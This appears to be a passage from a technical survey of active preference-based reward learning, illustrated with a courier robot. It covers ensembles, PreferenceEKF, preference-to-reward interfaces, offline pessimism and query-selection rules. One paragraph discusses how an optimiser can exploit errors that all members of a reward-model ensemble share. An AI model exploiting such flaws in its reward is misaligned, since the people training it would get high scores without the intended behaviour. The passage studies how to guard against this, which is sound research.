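Often nobody knows the right features in advance. A neural network can learn them from states or camera images by minimising the same logistic loss, but the predicted return is then no longer linear in the parameters, so the loss is no longer convex and the ellipsoid above no longer applies. The most common substitute is an ensemble of networks trained on the same answers from different random starting points, sometimes with different resamples of the data. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and the standard deviation is the measure of uncertainty.

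Training K networks takes roughly K times as much computation as training one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language models, describes versions that need less computation because they share one pretrained network and train only small separate parts on top. It finds that the size and initialisation of the model affect the results most.

Networks can agree and still be wrong, because part of each network's error is shared by all of them and part is its own. Averaging the networks reduces only the individual part, and their disagreement measures only that part. Suppose all the near-misses in the courier's training data happened downtown. Every network might learn to penalise driving downtown, and all of them would then give similarly high rewards to a run with five near-misses in the suburbs. A query selector that looks for disagreement would not prioritise that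 run.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses this split and shows that an error that shifts all the candidates' scores equally does no harm, because it doesn't change which candidate scores highest. But if the ensemble members share an error that differs between candidates, it survives averaging and an optimiser can exploit it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such errors in language models. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Some flaws remained because every member had them.

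Disagreement within an ensemble carries some information about its error. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested this on synthetic data with known noise and found that an ensemble's uncertainty predicted its errors moderately well, and better when the ensemble was larger.

### PreferenceEKF: tracking uncertainty in a subspace

A full Bayesian posterior over a network's parameters would avoid training many networks, but it is too large to handle. Even for a small network with 5,000 parameters, the covariance matrix has 25 million entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) lets the parameters vary only along a few hundred directions. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a network on eight answered queries and saves 200 snapshots of the parameters as it trains. A singular value decomposition of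 the snapshots gives 200 directions, which form the columns of a matrix A. From then on, the parameters are θ* + Az, where θ* is the last snapshot and z is a vector of 200 numbers.

The method keeps a Gaussian distribution over z, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and updates it with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use such filters to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is z, and the measurement is the evaluator's answer y. For each answer, the filter computes the predicted probability p that the first trajectory wins and the gradient h of that probability with respect to z. In simplified form, the update is:

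s = hᵀΣh + v, k = Σh/s

μ ← μ + k(y − p), Σ ← Σ − s k kᵀ

A surprising answer moves the mean a long way, especially in directions that are still uncertain, and every answer reduces the uncertainty along h. Each update adds h hᵀ/v to the inverse of Σ, which therefore accumulates information in the same way as the design matrix.

The number v is the assumed variance of the noise in an answer, which Zhou and Biyik fix at 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, so the filter gives answers to close comparisons more weight than that model justifies. If v is too small and the initial covariance too large, the network overfits after a few queries, and with the opposite settings it hardly learns.

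Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on twelve simulated tasks involving walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step clips. A program answered them, with about 5–15% of its answers wrong. The score was the average log-probability that the learned reward gave to the answers on 3,000 test pairs. Averaged over the course of learning, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than an ensemble of five networks and over 0.2 higher than two other approximations, dropout and Laplace. It scored about the same as a method that samples only the last layer of the network by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), but took 12 minutes instead of 780. The ensemble took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF is faster mostly because it updates on only the newest answer, while the other methods retrain on all the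 answers so far.

In a separate test of scaling, PreferenceEKF with five sampled networks reached a log-probability of −0.22, and an ensemble of five reached −0.52. These correspond to typical probabilities of 80% and 60% for the right answer. With 100 networks, the ensemble improved to −0.31, close to PreferenceEKF's −0.26. Much of the gap at five networks is therefore due to the ensemble's small size, though training many more networks is usually impractical.

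Better uncertainty estimates did little to improve query selection. Choosing queries actively instead of at random raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01 (p = 0.077), but the ensemble's by 0.12. Since PreferenceEKF led by 0.05 with active queries, it must have led by about 0.16 with random ones. It therefore does better mainly because it learns more from whatever answers it gets. With crowd-sourced human answers, no method fitted the data well, and none did better with active queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all methods, and either matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse.

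### Choosing an estimator

| Method | What a query selector gets | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | A guaranteed range for any pair's return difference | About d² operations per query | Wrong or missing features; a very large radius when κ is large |
| Posterior over weights | Sampled weights and a probability for each answer | Sampling again after each answer | Wrong features, or several evaluators treated as one |
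| Ensemble | A few networks whose predictions it can compare | Training every network | Errors that all members share |
| PreferenceEKF | As many sampled networks as it needs | One small update per answer, after a warm-up | Good rewards outside the subspace; badly chosen noise settings; mixed preferences |

If the features are known and few, sampling from a posterior is computationally practical and gives a much tighter estimate of the uncertainty than the guaranteed ellipsoid. V is still useful in that case because it tracks, with little computation, which directions the robot's questions have neglected. A neural reward has no comparable guarantee, and a selector that relies on disagreement should also include some random questions, since they can reveal errors that the sampled networks share.

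## From comparisons to a policy

The courier robot needs a policy, not just an estimated reward, to decide which way to turn. Most methods train a policy on the estimate, but some learn one directly from the answers. When preferences contain cycles, no reward fits them, so the goal must also be redefined.

### Training on the estimated reward

The most common method passes the estimated reward to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Theorists often treat this step as an RL oracle, a subroutine that returns a near-optimal policy for any reward function it receives. This assumption lets them study how to choose questions separately from how to train policies, but it hides the episodes the oracle has to run to learn the transition probabilities when they are unknown. If they are known, the oracle needs only computation.

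For a small MDP with S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues cite an algorithm that needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy. For the courier's town, with 400 combinations of corner and direction, runs of 20 steps and ε = 1, that is about three million episodes for a single reward function. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm trains on a newly drawn reward in every round. Later rounds can reuse what the robot has learned about traffic, but a regret formula that counts two policies per round leaves out every episode inside the oracle, including those with near-misses on real streets.

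One could instead learn the whole reward first and train only once. Wang and colleagues argue that, without a good archive of recorded behaviour, collecting the necessary trajectories is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. The robot would have to visit every part of town, including parts where no good policy goes. Asking the evaluator about every trajectory the RL algorithm produces would avoid the extra exploration, but could take millions of questions, and training would pause for each one.

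### The Preference-to-Reward Interface

Wang and colleagues propose a middle way, the Preference-to-Reward Interface. The RL algorithm explores as usual and requests a reward for each trajectory τ. The interface supplies the reward, and turns to the evaluator only if earlier answers do not settle it:

1. Before training, it runs a random policy once and keeps the result, τ₀, as a fixed reference. It also starts a candidate set containing every reward function under consideration.
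2. When a request for τ arrives, it computes the return of τ minus the return of τ₀ under each candidate. If the results all lie within 2ε₀ of each other, it replies with any one of them.
3. Otherwise it asks the evaluator to compare τ with τ₀ m times. Inverting the preference curve at the share of wins gives an estimate of the return difference, which becomes the reply.
4. It then removes the candidates whose squared errors on all such estimates add up to more than a threshold.

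Every reply is off by the same constant, the return of τ₀, so the best policy stays the same when all episodes have equal length.

Suppose the random policy never leaves the depot, so τ₀ is D. The RL algorithm first produces B, which the evaluator prefers to D 88% of the time. The return difference is therefore 2, and a delivery is worth 1. The algorithm then produces A, which the evaluator prefers to D 73% of the time, so A's three deliveries and one near-miss are together worth 1, and a near-miss is worth −2. When the algorithm produces C, all remaining candidates give it a return close to D's, so the interface replies without asking the evaluator. For G, candidates with near-miss weights between −2.1 and −1.9 give returns between −10.5 and −9.5. If the tolerance is tighter than that, the interface has to ask the evaluator to compare G with D, even though the evaluator gives the same answer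 99.995% of the time. The interface cannot pick a more informative partner for G because the reference is fixed.

The guarantee applies to any RL algorithm that still finds an ε-optimal policy when each reward is off by up to g(ε). With the interface, such an algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards. The number of queries is at most of order κ²d²/g(ε)², ignoring logarithms. The "eluder dimension" d of the reward class is roughly the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which each return cannot be predicted from the earlier ones. For linear rewards, it is about the number of features. The proof shows that the true reward stays in the candidate set, so the interface's replies are accurate, and that the candidates can disagree about a new trajectory only about d times. Training therefore pauses only about d times, and the bound on queries does not grow with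 the number of episodes.

The query bound is not always independent of the length of training. Wang and colleagues show how to make any RL algorithm tolerate small errors, but only with a tolerance of one over the number of episodes, so the query bound then grows with the square of that number. The saving in queries also depends on having few features. If each of the town's 400 combinations has its own reward, the bound allows about 500 times as many queries as episodes. Many standard RL algorithms also need a reward for each step, so the evaluator would have to compare single turns instead of whole runs.

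The m repetitions are also a practical problem. Estimating the difference between A and D to within 0.1 takes about 500 answers, and one person asked 500 times would probably repeat their first answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a ranking model that treats copies of the same two items as independent comparisons. Their second algorithm, P-OMLE, builds the comparisons into the RL algorithm and makes one query per round. Its query bound grows linearly with d, while the interface's bound for the same type of problem grows with d³.

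### A reduction that fails

A simpler way to reuse existing algorithms is to treat each comparison as feedback on a single run, but this goes wrong. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, consider an MDP made of two copies of the original one. A policy in this paired MDP is a pair of policies, one for each copy, and its return is the first trajectory's return minus the second's. A comparison in the original problem is then ordinary feedback on a single run in the paired problem, so any low-regret algorithm for such feedback could be applied.

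The algorithm will learn to maximise the difference. If the courier's best policy always produces B and its worst always produces G, the algorithm ends up running those two, for a difference of 12. In the original problem, the regret of this pair is (0 + 12)/2 = 6 in every round. Kausik and colleagues prove that this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for every algorithm that does well on the paired problem.

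This is consistent with the guarantee for the Preference-to-Reward Interface. That interface fixes the reference trajectory, so the algorithm can increase the difference only by improving the other trajectory. In the paired problem, it can also increase the difference by making the second trajectory worse. The performance measures differ too. Wang and colleagues count episodes and queries until the agent has a good policy, whereas Kausik and colleagues count the loss from both policies in every round, because people who receive two options usually want both to be good. By that measure, a fixed reference also causes losses. A perfect courier that had to run D alongside B would lose (0 + 2)/2 = 1 in every round.

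Conversely, the failed reduction does find a good policy, because the difference can be close to its maximum only if the first policy is close to optimal. A robot in a simulator could ignore the terrible second policy, although it would learn very little from questions like B against G.

Kausik and colleagues repair the reduction for algorithms based on optimism, which explore by acting as if the most favourable plausible model were true. The repaired version keeps a set of plausible models, shortlists the policies that are optimal under at least one of them, and runs the two whose difference in value is most uncertain. Once the answers have shown that near-misses are bad, a policy that produces G is no longer on the shortlist. For the algorithm they analyse in detail, regret grows only like the square root of the number of rounds.

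### Learning from a fixed archive

Sometimes the comparisons already exist and the learner can neither ask more questions nor run new episodes. A policy trained on the estimated reward may then favour behaviour whose reward is badly estimated. The four-option example by Zhu and colleagues from the previous section shows how, and we can adapt it to the courier using four simple runs. The archive holds 999 comparisons of E with F and one of F with D. The evaluator gets the comparison of F with D wrong 12% of the time, and the table shows the consequences of that error.

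| Run | Deliveries | Near-misses | True return | Estimated return | Uncertainty | Pessimistic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3.8 | 0.71 | −3.3 |
| F | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2.8 | 0.71 | −4.2 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.7 |

E and F differ only in a delivery, so the archive gives a good estimate of a delivery's value. The estimated value of a near-miss depends on one wrong answer, and maximum likelihood makes it as large as the limit on the weights allows (here a length of 3). The robot therefore chooses E over K and loses 2. More comparisons of E with F would not reduce the 12% risk. In the original example, the crucial answer is wrong 27% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues simulated that example with up to 500 comparisons, the estimate converged in the directions that the data measured, but the policy did not become good.

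The remedy is pessimism. The learner scores each policy by the lowest value that is consistent with the data:

pessimistic value = ⟨θ̂, x⟩ − β√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

Here x is the policy's average feature vector minus that of a reference, V is the design matrix and β is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. The table uses D as the reference, λ = 1 and β = 10, and the robot now correctly chooses K. But too much pessimism keeps the robot in the depot, because K's score falls below zero if β exceeds 31. The guaranteed radius from the previous section is at least 40 here, so a robot that used it would need a larger archive before it delivered anything.

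Subtracting a reference cancels whatever all runs have in common, such as one departure from the depot, whose worth no comparison can show.

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee depends on how well the archive covers the optimal policy. With x now the feature difference between that policy and the reference, define

C = √(n xᵀV⁻¹x)

The pessimistic policy's suboptimality is then at most of order Cκ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. C is about 1 for K and 22 for E. K does not appear in the archive, but the archive covers it because E and F differ in the same feature that distinguishes K from D. The archive does not need to cover bad policies, since pessimism already steers the learner away from them.

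Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to rewards that are not linear. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the best, and picks the policy whose worst-case advantage over the reference is largest. Their coverage coefficient is the error a wrong reward function could make on the value difference between the target policy and the reference, divided by its typical error on the archived pairs. If the reference is the policy that recorded the archive, FREEHAND's policy is at least as good, with high probability. The worst-case search is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict likelihood limit with a penalty.

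They also prove that covering each step separately is not enough. Suppose the courier passes two junctions, and in every archived run it turned left at both or right at both. The evaluator is indifferent between these runs. This is consistent with a reward that makes left then right the best route, but equally with one that makes right then left the best. No number of such comparisons would reveal which is better, even though every individual turn is common in the archive. If the archive also recorded numerical rewards at each junction, it would reveal the best route. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore assumes that the archive covers whole trajectories, a condition that can become exponentially more demanding as episodes get longer.

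Coverage of single steps can suffice under further assumptions. If the archived courier had chosen each turn independently, mixed routes would also appear, and comparing them would separate the effects of the two junctions. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on step-level coverage and on constants that measure how clearly preferences reflect returns. This is compatible with the result of Zhan and colleagues, who show only that step-level coverage is insufficient without additional assumptions.

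### Learning without a reward model

A reward model can overfit the answers or give the policy wrong rewards in places that the answers don't cover. Some algorithms avoid using a reward model by comparing actions or policies directly. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each state, it tries one action M times and another action M times, then follows the best policy found so far for the later steps. The evaluator says which batch of M trajectories is better on average. Once these comparisons have identified the best action at every state with enough confidence, the algorithm moves one step earlier.

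Batches are necessary because the better action can lose most single comparisons. Staying in the depot, for example, loses most single comparisons against the reckless courier, which gets A nine times in ten and G otherwise. In batches of ten, the reckless courier loses 65% of the time, because one G outweighs nine As. But in batches of twelve it wins 66% of the time, because one G does not outweigh eleven As. The guarantee therefore requires a carefully chosen batch size. In its basic form, it also assumes that the evaluator judges averages without error. Each answer still provides one bit of information, but the evaluator has to watch two batches of M trajectories to give it.

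*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) presents an algorithm that improves a neural policy by making small random changes to its parameters. After each change, the algorithm runs the old and new policies and asks M evaluators to compare each pair of trajectories. It inverts the preference curve to convert the share of votes into a difference in return, then averages these differences to determine whether the change helped. It moves the parameters towards changes that helped and away from those that did not. Because it averages returns instead of wins, it does not wrongly favour the reckless policy.

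In Zhang and Ying's simulations with random dynamics, this approach outperformed standard methods, including one with a reward model. The theory, however, guarantees only a policy that no small change improves. One term of the error bound is d²√(log M / M), where d is now the number of parameters. For a tiny network with 100 parameters, this term falls below 1 only when M reaches about two billion.

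Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It assumes that evaluators judge how close each decision was to the best available one, and not how much reward the run collected. The shortfall of an action a in state s is its advantage, A*(s, a), the value lost by taking a and acting optimally afterwards, with a minus sign. If the optimal policy includes a small bonus for randomness, A*(s, a) equals c log π*(a | s) for a constant c. The preference model then contains only the policy:

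P(τ preferred to τ′) = σ(c Σ log π(a | s) over τ − c Σ log π(a | s) over τ′)

Fitting π is ordinary supervised learning, and it remains valid when the dynamics are random. Direct preference optimisation, a related method for language models, relies on a formula that Zhang and Ying note holds only for bandits and deterministic transitions.

The assumption about evaluators is strong. If a child runs into the road in front of a carefully driven robot, an evaluator who judges decisions should overlook the near-miss, while one who judges results should count it against the robot. Zhan and colleagues analyse a version in which evaluators compare two actions in the same state by their advantages. The learner fits the advantages and picks the action with the highest advantage in each state, without pessimism. Coverage of state–action pairs is enough if near-ties between the best action and its rivals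 are rare.

All these methods lack two benefits of a reward model. When the algorithm is estimating two weights, an answer about A and B changes the predicted return of every other run, but in a duel between two actions, the answer gives information only about that duel. A learned reward can also be used to train a new policy after the town changes its streets, whereas a learned policy or advantage depends on the old streets.

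### When preferences run in circles

People don't always rank trajectories consistently, but a reward model does. Suppose the courier can produce a fast, quiet or cautious run. The evaluator prefers fast to quiet 90% of the time, quiet to cautious 70% of the time, and cautious to fast 60% of the time. No reward model can give fast a higher return than quiet, quiet a higher return than cautious, and cautious a higher return than fast.

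Wang and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Such a policy always exists as long as it is allowed to choose at random. In the example, it produces a fast run with probability 2/7, a quiet one with probability 1/7 and a cautious one with probability 4/7. Against a rival that always drives fast, it wins with probability 2/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 0.1 + 4/7 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the result is the same against a rival that is always quiet or always cautious.

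One can find this policy by setting up a game in which each of two players controls a separate copy of the MDP and sees only that copy. If M[τ, τ′] is the probability that the evaluator prefers τ to τ′, the first player chooses π to maximise the average of M[τ, τ′], and the second chooses π′ to minimise it. A policy that is a best reply to itself in this game is a von Neumann winner. The failed reduction also used two copies, but a single learner controlled both and gained by making the second policy lose. Here the second player gains when its own policy wins, so both policies improve.

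If the evaluator judges only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, each player can run an existing algorithm for MDPs whose rewards an opponent may change in every episode. After each pair of episodes, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. If both algorithms have low regret, their average behaviour approaches a von Neumann winner. Each pair of episodes requires one answer, so extra simulation no longer reduces the number of questions. For preferences that depend on whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt a more general algorithm that estimates both the dynamics and the table of preferences M.

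If a reward explains the preferences and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy, but with random transitions it may not be. For example, if the courier can only drive recklessly or stay in the depot, the von Neumann winner is the reckless policy, because the comparisons ignore how bad its occasional disasters are.

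## Scoring how informative a pair is

An acquisition rule scores each candidate pair, and the algorithm asks about the pair with the highest score. Most rules need several plausible reward functions, such as posterior samples or ensemble members. For each reward function, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the first trajectory is preferred. These probabilities are p₁, …, p_M, and their average is p̄. If the probabilities are all equal, the answer cannot help distinguish the reward functions.

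### Five rules

Suppose the courier robot knows that a delivery is worth 1 and considers five weights for a near-miss equally likely: −3, −2, −1, 0 and +1. Under these weights, the probabilities that A beats B are 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, so their mean p̄ is 0.5. The table shows the scores of four pairs under five rules. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits, which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer.

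| Rule | Formula | A, B | C, D | B, G | B, identical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer uncertainty | H(p̄) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Volume removal | 2p̄(1 − p̄) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement | average of (pₘ − p̄)² | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Information gain | H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0 |
| V⁻¹ norm | √(xᵀV⁻¹x) | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 0 |

Answer uncertainty is highest when the algorithm cannot predict what the evaluator will choose.

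In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used volume removal to choose questions for a simulated car. The Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each weight by a number below 1, and the "volume removed" is the total probability lost before rescaling. If p̄ is the predicted probability that the first trajectory wins, the loss is 1 − p̄ when it wins and p̄ when it loses. The expected loss is p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

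Disagreement measures how much the predictions vary across reward functions. The table uses predicted probabilities, but Zhou and Biyik use only each reward function's predicted winner, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one.

Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 paper scores a pair by its information gain, the expected drop in the entropy of the belief about the weights. Computing this drop directly would require a new posterior for every possible answer to every pair. Because the mutual information between the answer and the weights is symmetric, the algorithm can instead take the entropy of the answer and subtract the entropy that would remain if the weights were known. The remaining entropy comes from the evaluator's inconsistency, which gives no information about the weights.

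The V⁻¹ norm is the confidence ellipsoid's uncertainty about the pair's return difference, without the factor β. Computing it requires no sampled rewards or predicted answers. The last row of the table treats both weights as unknown and uses V = I, which is the value of V before the first question when λ = 1.

### Why identical trajectories can win

If two runs have the same features, either answer is equally likely under any weights, so answer uncertainty is 1 bit and volume removal is ½, the maximum for each score. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a query with identical options always maximises volume removal. The answer halves the probability of every weight, and rescaling restores the old belief, so the robot would learn nothing from ten such questions even though they would remove 99.9% of the volume.

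For two-option questions, volume removal ranks pairs in the same order as answer uncertainty, because both scores depend only on how close p̄ is to ½. Both give the same score to a pair on which every reward function predicts a coin flip, such as two identical trajectories, and a pair on which half the reward functions confidently predict one answer and half the other. Information gain distinguishes these pairs. It is 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value, for identical trajectories and close to 1 bit for the confident split.

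Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper that the score has many local maxima, so an optimiser often stops at an informative pair before it finds a useless one. Letting the evaluator answer "about equal" also helps. In their model, an evaluator who sees two identical trajectories says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. Because the three answers are not equally likely, the identical pair no longer has the highest score.

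### How the other rules differ

Disagreement, information gain and the V⁻¹ norm all rank B against G first in the table, but they differ more once the robot has a fairly precise estimate. Suppose the remaining uncertainty about a pair's return difference has variance s², and the preference curve has slope σ′ at the estimate. Disagreement is then approximately (σ′)²s², and information gain is approximately σ′s²/2 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The squared V⁻¹ norm is proportional to s² and does not depend on σ′. The V⁻¹ norm therefore does not penalise questions with predictable answers, where σ′ is small, while disagreement penalises them more heavily than information gain does.

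Suppose the robot asks about B and G, and the evaluator chooses B. The information gain from asking about them again falls from 0.59 to 0.11 bits, so C against D now ranks first, at 0.41 bits. The V⁻¹ norm also ranks C against D first. But once the robot has asked about C and D, the V⁻¹ norm puts B against G narrowly first again, at 0.983 to 0.976, even though the evaluator is very likely to repeat the earlier answer. Information gain still ranks C against D above B against G, whether the evaluator chose C or D.

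An advantage of the V⁻¹ norm over information gain is that a wrong belief about the weights cannot distort it. Information gain depends on the posterior, so if the posterior is concentrated around a wrong value along some direction, pairs that would test that direction get low scores.

### Comparisons on simulated and real robots

In Sadigh and colleagues' driving simulation, volume removal with newly constructed trajectories learned the reward faster than methods that did not actively choose questions or did not construct new trajectories.

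Bıyık and colleagues then compared volume removal with information gain on four simulated tasks: a linear dynamical system, a car on a highway, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle. They drew 100 random reward functions, and both rules chose from 500,000 random pairs. With information gain, the learned weights aligned with the true ones faster on all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" option. The simulated evaluators also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain, especially to the early questions.

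In the same paper's user study, 15 participants taught the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 taught a real robot arm. On each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. They found the information-gain questions easier. For the car and the tossing robot, they then saw one trajectory optimised for each of the two learned rewards, and on average they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The study did not include randomly chosen questions, so it does not show how either rule compares with asking at random.

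Volume removal needed far fewer questions when it started from one demonstration of the task. Without a demonstration, it needed 30 questions on the driving task, 35 on a lunar-landing task and 20 with the simulated arm to match the accuracy it reached after 10 questions with one demonstration. With the arm, starting from three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning, because good demonstrations were hard to give and poor ones pulled the initial belief away from the true weights.

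Zhou and Biyik tested three rules with neural reward models in the 60-question experiments described earlier. Information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then answer uncertainty. Active selection with information gain matched or beat random selection for all five ways of representing uncertainty. With the other two rules, active selection did not beat random selection for PreferenceEKF or last-layer MCMC, the two methods that learned best. Even information gain improved PreferenceEKF only slightly, so a better rule can add little when the model already learns well from random questions.

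### Learning only what changes behaviour

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the reward, even if it wouldn't change what the robot does. Two reward functions can differ a lot and still lead the robot to do the same thing.

Suppose earlier answers have left three possible weights for a near-miss: −6 with probability 45%, −2 with probability 45%, and −0.5 with probability 10%. Of the courier's runs, B is best under −6 and −2, and C is best under −0.5, so learning whether the weight is −6 or −2 would not change what the robot does. But the most informative question distinguishes between those two weights. It compares C with F, the run with one near-miss and no deliveries.

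| Pair | Information gain (bits) | Chance that two plausible rewards pick the same best run |
|---|---|---|
| No question | – | 82% |
| C, F | 0.50 | 83% |
| C, D | 0.43 | 86% |
| B, C | 0.23 | 89% |

The last column applies a general rule proposed in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024). The designer chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar the consequences of two reward functions are. In the table, f is 1 if both favour the same run and 0 otherwise. The algorithm asks the question expected to give the highest average f between two reward functions drawn from the updated posterior.

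Ideally, it would measure the similarity between the learned reward and the true one, but it doesn't know the true one. It therefore lets one posterior sample play the part of the truth and compares another sample with it. Ellis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write the score as

Σ_q E[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | w) ]

where q runs over the possible answers, and w and w′ are independent samples from the current posterior. The algorithm can draw one set of samples and use it to score every pair, instead of drawing new samples for every possible answer. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w after the answer.

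Maximum-regret selection, an earlier rule that Ellis and colleagues discuss, also looks at consequences. It considers two possible rewards w and w′ and finds the best trajectory for each, τ and τ′. It then adds up what the robot would lose by following τ′ if w were true and by following τ if w′ were true, and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both rewards:

P(w) P(w′) [ R_w(τ) − R_w(τ′) + R_w′(τ′) − R_w′(τ) ]

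Here R_w is the return under w. The algorithm asks about the two trajectories for which this product is largest. For the weights −6 and −0.5, the trajectories are B and C, and the product is 0.45 × 0.10 × (10 + 1) = 0.50. For −2 and −0.5 it is 0.14, and for −6 and −2 it is zero because B is best under both. So the robot asks about B and C, which are also the best pair in the last column of the table. When the loss is large, the returns differ a lot under at least one of the two rewards, so the question also tends to be easy to answer if that reward is the true one.

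The drawback is that the algorithm must find the best trajectory for every reward it considers. For the courier, this means looking through a handful of recorded runs, but in a large MDP it means calling an RL oracle once for each sampled reward. Ellis and colleagues' rule avoids this search if f compares, for example, how two rewards rank a fixed set of trajectories.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. One measures whether two rewards predict the same answers, another how similarly they distribute probability over a set of trajectories, and the third uses EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores potential shaping. In each experiment, the algorithm asked simulated evaluators about one domain and then had to predict preferences in another:

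- In a synthetic test, the reward had 15 features, and ten of them had a different distribution in the new domain.
- In a simulated feeding task, the algorithm asked about one model of robot arm and had to learn where a different arm should hold a spoon.
- In a text task, it asked about comments from a veterinary forum and had to judge comments from a philosophy forum.

The new rule outperformed information gain in all three experiments, by up to 85%. Part of the advantage came from examples from the new domain, which f used and information gain could not. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of how much the rule would help when the robot learns and works in the same place. The version of f that matched the final measure was usually the best, but in the text task the version based on predicted answers eventually did best on both measures.

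Ignoring differences that don't matter today can be a mistake if the task changes. Suppose a new road lets the courier make nine deliveries with two near-misses. That run is worth −3 if a near-miss has weight −6 and 5 if the weight is −2, while B is worth 2. The answer about C and F, which was useless before, would now help decide which route to take. A designer who knows about the road in advance can include such runs when defining f. Otherwise, the designer has a reason to learn the reward more broadly, even if it takes more questions.

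### The cost of looking one question ahead

All these rules are greedy, meaning they score a question by what its own answer is likely to achieve and ignore which questions it might lead to. Finding the best sequence of questions, where each can depend on earlier answers, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems.

Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best adaptive strategy with the same number of questions, provided the objective has two properties. The first, adaptive submodularity, requires that the expected benefit of a question never rises as answers come in. The second requires that asking a question never makes the objective worse on average. Ellis and colleagues show that their rule has this guarantee if f leads to an objective with both properties, but they do not prove that any of their three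 versions does.

Information gain does not satisfy the condition, because a surprising answer can make another question more valuable. Suppose the robot is 98% sure that a near-miss has weight −2 and gives 1% each to 0 and +1. Comparing B with G would yield only 0.08 bits. Now suppose the evaluator compares two other runs and prefers the one with eight more deliveries and eight more near-misses. This answer almost rules out −2, and comparing B with G would now yield 0.60 bits. A greedy algorithm ignores this possible benefit when it decides whether to ask about those two runs.

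In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that information gain has a near-optimality guarantee. They based the claim on ordinary submodularity, which concerns sets of questions fixed in advance. In a 2020 paper, they corrected this and stated that information gain has no such guarantee. Volume removal has one, but it covers only the amount of volume removed, and comparing two identical trajectories also removes a lot of volume.

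Bıyık and colleagues also use one-step scores to decide when to stop. They stop when every question's cost exceeds its information gain. Their proof that this rule is optimal compares stopping only with asking a fixed list of further questions, so the rule can stop too early when a surprising answer would have made a later question worthwhile.

### Choosing from a pool or constructing new pairs

A pool-based algorithm scores pairs of trajectories that already exist, while query synthesis constructs new trajectories to compare. Scoring a large pool is simple, but the pool may not contain the right comparison, for example if none of the courier's recorded runs includes a near-miss.

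Synthesis can produce such a pair by searching over the robot's actions, if the robot can predict where those actions lead. The search can be slow. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' user studies, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), by El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, tries both approaches on model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans a short way ahead by minimising an objective function, carries out the first action, and then plans again. The task was to learn an objective for bringing three masses connected by springs to rest. Trajectories were compared by a formula, which ranked the one that settled sooner higher and broke ties in favour of the smaller peak force.

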